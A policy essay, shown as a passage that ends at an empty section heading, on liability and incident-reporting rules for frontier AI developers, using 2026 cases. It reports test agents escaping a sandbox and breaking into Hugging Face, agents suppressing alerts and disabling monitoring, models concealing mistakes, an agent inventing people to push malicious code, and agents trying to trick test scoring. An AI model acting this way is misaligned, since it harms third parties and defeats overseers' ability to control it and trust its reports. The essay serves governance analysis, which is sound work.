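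Friedman writes that the firms would "monitor, discipline, and cooperate with one another". Neither the essay nor Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, a summary on a University of Oxford law blog, discusses whether the firms would tell the authorities what they found. Both are short versions of a longer paper.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019) had earlier proposed a fund for a different purpose. In *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, they suggested AI guarantee schemes, modelled on financial regulation, for harm that nobody could have foreseen, because existing law struggles to hold anyone responsible for it. They feared that uncertainty about how courts would handle such cases would discourage people from investing in AI or using it.

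### Whether the firms would take more risks

People tend to be less careful when someone else will bear part of the loss, which economists call moral hazard. If developers A, B and C have to pay for developer D's disaster, D might take bigger risks.

Friedman's main answer is to make D pay everything it has before the others pay anything. In the example, D loses its $24 billion with or without the scheme, so the scheme gives it no new reason to be either careless or careful. Any improvement in D's conduct has to come from pressure or help from A, B and C.

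Making D pay everything it has would also bankrupt it. Friedman sees a danger in this because D might be close to a safety breakthrough, or its staff and technology might end up with a less scrupulous owner or a foreign competitor. Friedman therefore considers different triggers for the others' payments, such as a fixed sum, a percentage of what the firm can pay, or a decision by a government agency. These bring back moral hazard. If the others had to pay for everything above $10 billion, D would keep $14 billion that it would otherwise have lost, and A, B and C would pay $50 billion instead of $36 billion. Friedman suggests treating their payments as a loan that D must repay, and restricting D's access to government grants and regulatory safe harbours.

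Friedman also argues that firms would take more care because safer firms would owe less. This is the weakest part of the answer, since computing power, parameters and revenue measure a firm's size better than its caution. C's share would stay the same if it doubled its safety staff, and would go up if it bought more computers for safety research. Trout makes a similar criticism of the American fund for oil spills, which the oil industry pays into through a fixed tax on each barrel, so careful and careless companies pay the same rate. Trout expects this kind of fund to produce the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance, and considers it reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

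Friedman's last reply is stronger. Moral hazard already exists, because a firm that can go bankrupt can leave its victims with the losses it cannot pay. Shared liability would move those losses to the firm's rivals, who can act beforehand to reduce the risk. The more reckless they believed D to be, the harder they would press it to change. But this argument assumes that rivals can see how D behaves. INPO's inspectors had access to Peach Bottom and still missed the sleeping operators, and AI firms have commercial reasons to deny each other access.

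### Two bills that follow the model

Friedman's group consists of rivals. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, would instead hold liable the companies that contributed to the AI model that caused the damage. In July 2026 it offered state legislatures two model bills, which have no legal force unless a legislature adopts them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would impose strict liability on developers for catastrophes. In a one-page summary, the institute (2026) compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, which remain dangerous even with safeguards. It also argues that victims cannot be expected to prove carelessness when the evidence is kept inside the developers' laboratories.

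The bill would apply only if a model caused at least one of the following:

- 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of damage to property within twelve months

The deaths and injuries could come from a single event or add up over twelve months across all of one developer's models. Small incidents could therefore count toward the threshold, though near misses never would. Eleven accidents that killed ten people each would reach it, so a developer whose models had already caused ninety deaths in a year would have a lot to lose if the next ten came to light.

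The bill would make every frontier developer in the "chain of development" jointly and severally liable. The chain includes whoever built the original model, whoever substantially improved it and whoever released the files that made the harmful use possible. A developer that trained a model from scratch and ran it on its own service would be the only one in the chain, so it would not have to pay for anyone else's failures. The bill would create a liable group mainly when one frontier developer builds on another's work.

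Suppose firm X publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Firm Y, another frontier developer, trains the model further, and the result does $2 billion of property damage. The victims could collect all of it from X. X could then seek contribution from Y, and the court would divide the loss according to how far each firm's work had caused it. If Y's share was 60 per cent, Y would owe X $1.2 billion. But if Y had only $500 million, X would bear $1.5 billion instead of its own $800 million share. X would therefore have a strong interest in who was training its model further, although it could do little about that once anyone could download the weights.

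The bill exempts most other businesses, including resellers, cloud providers, universities, and companies that use a model or build it into their products, as long as they are not affiliated with a developer. This condition stops a developer from escaping liability by running its model through a subsidiary. The bill would also cancel contracts that make customers cover a developer's liability, a practice the institute considers routine. An exempt hospital that used a model would be in much the same position as the General Electric engineers at Peach Bottom. It would be close enough to notice a failure but would owe nothing for it under this bill, though other laws might still make it pay.

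The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* takes the more conventional approach of treating a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer.

| | Strict-liability bill | Product-liability bill |
|---|---|---|
| What victims must show | The model caused a catastrophe | The model was defective and caused harm |
| Smallest harm covered | One of the catastrophe thresholds | No minimum |
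| Who may owe the whole loss | Frontier developers in the chain | Developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct was a proximate cause |
| How they divide it | By what each contributed to the harm | By the same test, plus each one's part in the defect and access to information |
| Who counts as a frontier developer | A company that has used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run and also controls a frontier model | A company that meets either condition |

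The last row could matter a great deal. Friedman warns that a rule based on a model's size may soon miss dangerous systems, because new designs can achieve the same abilities at a smaller scale. Unless the legislature set a lower threshold, the strict-liability bill would not cover a developer that stayed below 10²⁶ operations, however dangerous its model was, but the product-liability bill still would.

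Under the product-liability bill, the hospital is a deployer and may have to pay. If its staff ignored the model's warnings and a patient died, the patient's family could collect all the damages from the hospital, which would then have to pursue the developer for its share. A developer could avoid liability as the manufacturer by proving that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count as a substantial alteration.

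Reporting a near miss would not trigger a payment under this bill either. But a developer would have to keep incident reports for at least six years, and if a similar failure later hurt someone, the victim could use an old report to argue that the developer had known of the danger and failed to warn people. If the developer had destroyed the report, a court could assume that the missing record would have counted against the developer. A court judging whether a model was defective would also consider whether the companies involved had a channel for receiving reports of "harm or near-harm". So the bill would reward companies for collecting reports, but it would not require them to send the reports to anyone.

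### What becomes law in Europe on 9 December

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) works much like the product-liability bill. It makes companies liable for the damage that defective products, including software, cause to people. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that a developer of AI systems should count as a manufacturer. Companies responsible for the same damage are jointly and severally liable for it.

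Suppose a household robot injures its owner because of a defect in the AI model that controls it. The owner could claim the whole loss from the robot's maker, even if another company had built the model. The robot's maker therefore has a reason to question that company closely before buying the model. But a rival AI developer whose model is not in the robot owes nothing.

A directive generally gives people no claim against a private company until their country has put it into national law, and several countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and that twelve other countries had drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The new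 German rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The directive applies only to products that companies put on the market after 8 December, so courts will not decide many cases about AI for some time.

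Nobody can claim compensation for a near miss under the directive, because nobody has suffered damage. However, courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence. Reed Smith warns that in many member states this can include what in-house lawyers wrote, because the law there does not protect it. Years later, a claimant could obtain both an engineer's memo about a near miss and the legal department's reply.

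### Paying in advance through a pool or an insurer

Unlike the retrospective premium on reactors, insurance makes members pay before anything has gone wrong.

Shipowners have paid for each other's failures since the nineteenth century. The Merchant Shipping Act of 1854 exposed them to large new claims over injured crew, passengers and other people's property, which marine insurers did not want to cover. From 1855 the owners formed mutual clubs that used members' contributions to pay big claims against any one of them. Twelve clubs today insure more than 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share any claim above $10 million and together buy reinsurance for claims of up to $3.1 billion. Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, argues that AI companies are now in the same position as shipowners in the 1850s, because insurers such as W.R. Berkley and AIG have moved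 to exclude AI from their standard policies.

Afroze proposes similar pools for AI in finance, healthcare and human resources. Companies that sell AI systems would have to join, as would larger organisations that use them, such as employers that use AI for more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Victims would claim directly from the pool without proving anyone's fault. Members would pay according to how many people their systems affected and how good their safety practices were.

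Afroze suggests that a pool might pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools together might pay the next $450 million, and reinsurers might cover the rest. If a diagnostic system harmed many patients and the claims exceeded the healthcare pool's $50 million, banks in other pools would help pay for a hospital's mistake. Levinson's case for group sanctions is weak here because a bank knows very little about diagnostic software, so the pools' professional managers would have to do most of the monitoring.

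A member with good procedures for handling incidents would pay less, but Afroze does not say whether reporting an incident or near miss would raise its contribution. Afroze does specify that if a vendor had hidden a known flaw, the pool would compensate the victims and then recover the money from the vendor. Afroze credits the shipowners' clubs with large improvements in safety at sea but gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the clubs rather than from better ships and stricter laws.

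Under Trout's plan, the government would require only the few developers at the frontier to buy insurance, with cover of about $2 billion or more for named catastrophes. It would ban captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because a captive would do little to make its parent more careful. Trout contrasts this with requiring many companies to buy around $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Under that requirement, insurers would compete for business and wait to see what losses came in, and the largest developers would use captives.

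Ordinary insurers probably would not sell the coverage Trout wants developers to buy. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, but that the market would fail much above $500 million. Even at 10 per cent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. Trout therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, as reactor owners did, and to threaten them with a more expensive joint underwriting association if they refuse. In such an association, the state forces insurance companies to cover the developers together. The insurance companies would bear the losses, so only the mutual would make developers bear each other's.

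Either insurer could respond to a near miss by charging the developer more, or by refusing to renew its policy until it fixed the fault. Trout concedes that insurers will struggle to judge how safe a particular company's technology is and will probably base premiums on cruder measures, such as the company's size and the industries it serves. If so, a near miss might affect the conditions of a developer's cover more than its price.

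Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Trout notes that critics of regulation by insurance have found insurers encouraging clients to hide information. A monopoly insurer might also want to keep safety standards low. If courts ask only whether a developer was as careful as the rest of the industry, an insurer that covers the whole industry saves money when nobody is very careful. Trout sees this as a reason to prefer strict liability, under which low standards would not protect anyone from liability.

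### Making one developer liable, or none

Lawmakers could instead make a single company liable for everything. Trout favours this alongside compulsory insurance. If victims can sue five companies over the same $2 billion disaster, all five need cover for it, and insurers must set aside capacity for up to $10 billion of policies against a single loss. With exclusive liability, one policy is enough. Victims know whom to sue, and suppliers and customers can discuss a failure without increasing their own liability. The Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill adopts part of this approach by exempting deployers. But exclusive liability brings back the judgment-proof problem if the liable company is too small to pay the damages, and it gives the other companies little financial reason to be careful.

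A liability shield goes further and protects the developer itself. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in February 2026 and supported by OpenAI, would have freed developers from liability for "critical harms" that they had not caused intentionally or recklessly. These harms included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion, as Tech Newsday reported in *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer would also have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026).

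These thresholds are close to those in the Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill, but they have the opposite effect. Suppose an AI agent acting on its own breaks into a power company's computers and does $2 billion of damage, and its developer was careless but not reckless. The developer would owe the full $2 billion under the institute's bill, but nothing under SB 3444 if it had published the two documents. Shared residual liability would not help the victims either, because the other firms pay only after a court has found the first one liable.

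A liability shield gives developers less reason to hide honest mistakes, since they cannot lose a lawsuit over them. But SB 3444 tied its protection to publishing plans and risk assessments, not to reporting incidents. Reporting near misses would also still carry legal risk, because a developer that had reported three of the same kind and changed nothing would have given a future victim good evidence of recklessness.

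Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that the bill was unlikely to pass, because it was weak on corporate liability and Illinois had been a leader in regulating AI. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to BillTrack50 (2026), and by July it had not reached the House.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The plan would not make developers liable for each other's failures.

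Some lawyers doubt that any form of liability is enough. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a professor at Yale Law School, argues that courts should ask whether a developer was negligent instead of holding it strictly liable, partly because negligence takes better account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people. A developer under strict liability pays for all the harm its model does but collects only part of the benefit, so it might hold back a model that would do more good than harm. But Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, also considers liability inadequate for frontier AI and in some respects harmful, and wants the government or independent experts to investigate the risks in advance. Similarly, Chen and Hua find in an economic model of AI products that liability can work well for ordinary losses, but that rules limiting the risk directly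 can do better when a disaster would be too large for anyone to pay for.

Illinois moved in that direction on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed a different bill requiring large developers to report on safety and hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

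## What AI developers must report today and what they have disclosed

California has required the most advanced AI developers to report certain incidents since 1 January 2026, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. The European Union has a similar rule for the most capable general-purpose models. Each developer has to report only its own incidents, so a company that learns of a rival's failure does not have to report it.

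The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the amendments bring the RAISE Act into line with California's act. The new text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

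In Europe, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" report to the European Commission's AI Office, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026). The Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August, The Next Web reported (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026).

| | California | European Union | New York (from 2027) |
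|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A "critical safety incident" | A "serious incident" | Same as California |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | Without undue delay | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if someone may die or be badly hurt | 24 hours | No separate deadline in the Act | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
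| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Near misses | Only if the model deceived its developer | No duty to report | Same as California, but the office can ask for more |

### What counts as an incident

California's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts, and an event has to fit only one of them:

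- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The act reserves this term for risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
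- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

The first three parts require harm, so only the fourth can cover a near miss. If a model hides its activity from the developer's monitors and engineers stop it before it does any damage, the developer may have to report the incident. But if a model reaches a stranger's computer through a connection left open by mistake, without trying to deceive anyone, the developer does not have to report it unless a person is hurt or the damage is enormous.

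The act's fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is small for them, at less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Smaller developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under the act if they ignore it. In Europe, a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million.

California keeps incident reports out of its public records and will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027. A developer can therefore report an incident without telling its customers. But the state's attorney general may see the report, and the reporting law does not bar the state from using it against the developer.

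New York's version could eventually go further. Its new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could require reports of near misses without a new law. The large developers will split the office's running costs, much as reactor owners all pay for a common watchdog, although the developers' shares don't depend on anyone's incidents.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act creates a second reporting duty, for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. Pustozerova and colleagues write that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

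The postponed requirements include keeping logs for at least six months. A company might therefore have to report a serious incident before it has any duty to keep the records needed to explain it. The postponed chapter also contains the test for whether a system is high-risk, so lawyers may well dispute whether Article 73 binds anyone yet.

### How the Hugging Face break-in came to light

The largest AI incident of 2026 began while OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its experimental models could hack. The tests used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. Hundreds of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study that applies criminology to AI, reconstructs the incident from both companies' reports and from outside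 investigations.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices agents misbehaving, but the company does not respond adequately |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI rebuilds the service they were using to exchange messages |
| 8 July | Agents start exchanging messages there again |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose model was responsible |
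| 20 July | OpenAI connects the break-in to its own tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in it |
| 26 August | METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, publishes an independent investigation |

Hugging Face found and stopped the intruders without outside help, several days before OpenAI realised they were its own agents, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But Hugging Face's security software had given the first signals too low a priority to alert the staff on call. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes, in a somewhat scornful tone, that OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

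OpenAI went public within a day of making the connection, which would have met California's 15-day deadline had it applied. But about eight weeks had passed since OpenAI's team first saw something wrong. A deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident does not make developers look harder for incidents.

METR's investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Some had refused, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical".

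Hugging Face's engineers thought the agents did it to find the answers to OpenAI's test, but METR found that the agents' written reasoning more often showed curiosity about how the test was scored and a hope of tricking the scoring software. According to OpenAI, most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly inferred that the software also checked their method. Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why a model acted. The disagreement still matters, because hiding the answers more carefully would not stop an agent that already has them.

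### The other disclosures of the summer

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an account of three incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. In each, a model reached real companies' systems during a hacking exercise. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model put a malicious software package in a public repository, 15 systems installed it, and the model then got into a security company's database.

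Anthropic found these incidents by searching its own records. Its first search missed a fourth incident, which it found in a later review and included in a second assessment on 9 September, 41 days after the first report. It also changed its explanation. In July it had described the problem as closer to an operational failure than to a model failure, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing this. Anyone who relied on the company's first report would therefore have had the wrong number of incidents and a doubtful explanation of them.

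Outsiders discovered some near misses without any developer's help. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, examined public records of web activity and found three occasions in May and June when agents looked for weaknesses in public data providers' websites after failing to get data in the normal way. None of the attempts succeeded. Transluce linked two of them to OpenAI. It also found signs of similar behaviour as early as March, two months before the first activity OpenAI had disclosed.

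On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, published a report on 122 hacking tests it had run between 25 and 28 July with internet access deliberately switched on. In ten of the tests, agents took a total of 19 actions that the institute had not approved. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to try to persuade a volunteer software maintainer to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused, so this too was a near miss.

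In July, KQED warned that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean that their models had never escaped. Within weeks, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In September, The Indian Express reported Google's first known case in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

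### Whether California's law covered any of this

Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that nearly all the incidents they studied appear to fall outside California's definition. They offer this as a possible reading of the act and leave the legal question open. The first three parts of the definition are easy to rule out for the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody is known to have died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

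The fourth part is harder. The act excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer and get around its controls. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, though KQED reported that the act expressly excludes that kind of test. If some agents deceived OpenAI's monitoring during the test, the exclusion might not apply. The state would then have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue that hundreds of agents attacking a company without permission demonstrated that risk, and OpenAI's lawyers could reply that no catastrophe was close.

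This uncertainty is a weakness in the law because a developer decides whether an event is a critical safety incident before anyone else has seen the evidence. If it decides that the event is not one, it doesn't have to tell anyone about that decision. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI contacted law enforcement and other authorities about the break-in, but the act may not have required it to.

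European law may have a similar gap. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

### The incidents nobody has counted

Criminologists call crimes that never reach the official statistics the "dark figure", and Lemieux and Abouzeid apply the idea to AI. An incident is published only if it happens, somebody notices it and somebody chooses to disclose it, and each of these can change independently. In the training runs behind two of the cases OpenAI disclosed, its monitors covered only 20 per cent of the samples. In one of these cases, models were writing themselves instructions to conceal mistakes, and a monitor detected this after six weeks. OpenAI has said reviewing its old activity logs will take months, and it has been notifying dozens of outside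 organisations its agents may have affected.

Counting published incidents can make a careless developer look safe. Suppose developer A has 20 incidents in a year, notices 16 and publishes all 16. Developer B has 100 incidents, notices 20 because it monitors only a fifth of its agents, and publishes ten. B would look safer than A in the published record, even though it had five times as many incidents.

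*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that a rise in entries in public databases of AI incidents could come from more dangerous systems, heavier use or greater readiness to report failures. The data are better for self-driving cars in California, where companies testing them must report every collision and the state also has figures for the miles driven, so researchers can calculate collisions per mile.

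Only the British tests provide anything like this for AI agents. Unsanctioned actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs, about 8 per cent, and the institute also reported results for each model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the unsanctioned actions, in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 35 runs. These rates don't show how often such actions occur in ordinary use, because the institute had switched off safeguards that the public versions have. But they allow a fair comparison between models, which the companies' own disclosures do not.

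Other countries are not much further along. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI. Fewer than 30 per cent, so at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### What the authorities did next

After the break-in, the attorneys general of 15 American states, led by Iowa, wrote to OpenAI asking it to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop such tests until it could show that it could run them responsibly (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). California opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed the company at the end of the month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). At about the same time, reports emerged that the Federal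 Trade Commission was stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state is relying on two older and much broader laws, against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so it does not have to prove that the break-in was a critical safety incident.

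The complaint also contains the best available figures for the gap between what a developer knows and what it publishes. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. These are the state's figures, and the two totals may not count the same kinds of event. If they do, OpenAI had disclosed no more than a third of the incidents.

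The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court treated 80 incidents as one violation each and held both defendants responsible, the penalties would total only $400,000. But the court could count the violations very differently. The state is also asking OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, which could cost it far more.

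According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the month.

### Did disclosure bring on the lawsuit?

OpenAI announced its part in the break-in, published a detailed report, and was in court within four months. A lawyer at another AI company could conclude from this that OpenAI should have kept quiet. However, the break-in itself gave the authorities a reason to act, and Hugging Face had announced it five days before OpenAI did. If OpenAI had said nothing, investigators might never have traced the agents to it, or they might have done so in a week and also accused it of a cover-up.

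Much of California's case against OpenAI concerns what the company did not disclose. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and stonewalling state investigators (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). Fuller disclosure would probably have helped OpenAI on both points.

On other points, California used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes how the attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited an October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited a research report, published a month later, which found that more capable models were harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major developer has identified, and pointed to its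 reports as evidence of openness.

Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed break-ins, but California sued OpenAI and not Anthropic. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single agent, while OpenAI's involved hundreds, and OpenAI's best-known victim went public before the company did. Either difference could explain California's choice, which limits how useful the comparison is.

It is also too early to say whether the suit will deter other developers from disclosing incidents. Disclosures continued through the autumn, and California was already investigating OpenAI when the company published both of the reports that Bonta quoted. However, a company under investigation has less to lose by publishing than other developers do, because the state may soon obtain the information anyway. If a developer that is not under investigation decides to hide an incident, counts of disclosures will not show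 that decision.

Researchers could check whether the suit reduced reporting by collecting incidents that victims, evaluators or groups like Transluce discover independently, and calculating what share the developer had already reported. If that share fell after November 2026, and developers had not become worse at noticing their own incidents, the suit would be a plausible cause.

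## How group liability would change the decision to report an AI incident

No country has punished AI developers as a group for one member's incident, so predictions about how they would react are inferences. This section bases them on the reporting inequality, under which a company reports only if the penalty plus any retaliation would be less severe than the penalty it risks by keeping quiet. The incidents of 2026 provide a partial check by showing how much companies disclosed when each developer answered only for itself.

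Suppose a group of frontier developers faces one of three rules. The first is an equal fine, under which every member pays $100 million whenever the authority learns of an incident or near miss at any of them. Neither Friedman nor the Future of Life Institute proposes this rule, but it is the simplest form of group sanction. The second is Friedman's shared residual liability, under which the group covers what a responsible firm cannot pay. The third is joint and several liability, with contribution among the companies that helped cause the harm. Suppose also that retaliation costs a reporter $10 million, reporters get no discount, and hiding an incident carries no extra penalty.

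The percentages in this table are invented.

| Case | Who knows at first | Chance that outsiders find out |
|---|---|---|
| A near miss inside one developer | Some of its engineers | 5% |
| A fault in a shared deployment | A partner's engineers | 20% |
| A break-in at another company | The developer, the victim, or neither | 30% |
| A catastrophe | Everyone knows the harm, but few know the cause | 60% for the cause |

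### A near miss that nobody outside has seen

An agent at developer D copies files out of its test environment, and engineers fix the fault the same afternoon. Under the equal fine, reporting the near miss would cost D $110 million and staying silent would cost an expected $5 million, so D would almost certainly not report it.

Without such a fine, developers do publish some of these cases. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models and promised to publish more regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach*. In a group of six developers, an equal fine would have made those six reports cost each member $600 million. There may be many more cases. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were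 examining tens of thousands of episodes. If the authority counted only 100 out of 10,000 episodes, each member would owe $10 billion. A smaller fine would reduce these amounts, but reporting would still cost developers more than staying silent.

Under the other two rules, no one pays for a near miss, and reporting one doesn't change residual shares based on computing power and revenue. The remaining danger for a developer is that its report could be used as evidence against it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American courts typically don't hold a company liable for injuries it could not have foreseen. A developer that has reported a near miss will find it hard to argue that the next failure of the same kind was unforeseeable.

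That risk is probably small. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a similar fault later leads to a $500 million lawsuit, and the old report makes D 20 percentage points more likely to lose it. The report then costs D an expected $2 million. The true figure may be lower, because a court could order D to hand over its internal records anyway, and a developer that reported and fixed the fault would have good evidence that it took care.

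Shared residual liability also gives D's rivals a reason to want the information. In the four-firm example of Friedman's scheme, halving the risk of a disaster at D would save firm A about $9.9 million a year. If a report to the authority would halve that risk, A would recover the cost of retaliation in little more than a year. But A would probably try putting pressure on D in private first, since that could save the same money without angering D or frightening A's own customers.

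### A fault that a partner notices

Companies that use someone else's model may see its faults before the developer does. Suppose company Y runs customer-service agents on developer X's model, and Y's engineers notice an agent opening files it has no permission to read. If Y belongs to the group that pays the equal fine, reporting would cost it $110 million and silence an expected $20 million, so it keeps quiet. If Y is outside the group, it would not be fined, like the General Electric engineers who reported the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom. But X is its supplier, and losing access to the model could cost Y far more than $10 million.

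The testing company Irregular was in a similar position in 2026. It runs hacking exercises for the leading developers, and a mistake left some of the exercises connected to the internet. One exercise also used a fictional company name that matched a real website. Anthropic told Irregular about its models' break-ins on 27 July and disclosed them publicly three days later, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July. OpenAI's and Meta's cases were public by 7 August. Google confirmed its cases on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

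Google and Irregular therefore knew about the break-ins for about seven weeks before the public did. Google had contacted the affected companies but felt that the incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company timed its report to follow public comments from all the relevant customers, "out of respect for their respective processes". An ordinary commercial relationship was enough to delay Irregular's report, with no group sanction involved.

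An equal fine would have made the delay more valuable to everyone. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that Irregular treats all four developers' disclosures as part of one issue. If the authority had agreed, the first disclosure would have cost every member $100 million and the next three nothing. If it had counted each developer separately, Google's confirmation would have cost Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta another $100 million each, and all three would have preferred Google to stay quiet.

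Shared residual liability would not affect Y's decision, because Y is not a frontier developer and nobody has suffered a loss, but joint and several liability would, because Y might have to pay for later damage. Suppose the fault later does $2 billion of damage. A court might put Y's share at 60 per cent if Y had ignored the problem, but at 30 per cent if Y had warned X in writing, so the warning would save Y $600 million. A report to the authority would help Y in court just as much, but it would also anger X, so Y would probably write only to X.

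Such private pressure can still make models safer. After its review, Anthropic began requiring outside partners to meet conditions before testing unreleased models without safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

### A break-in that the victim may notice

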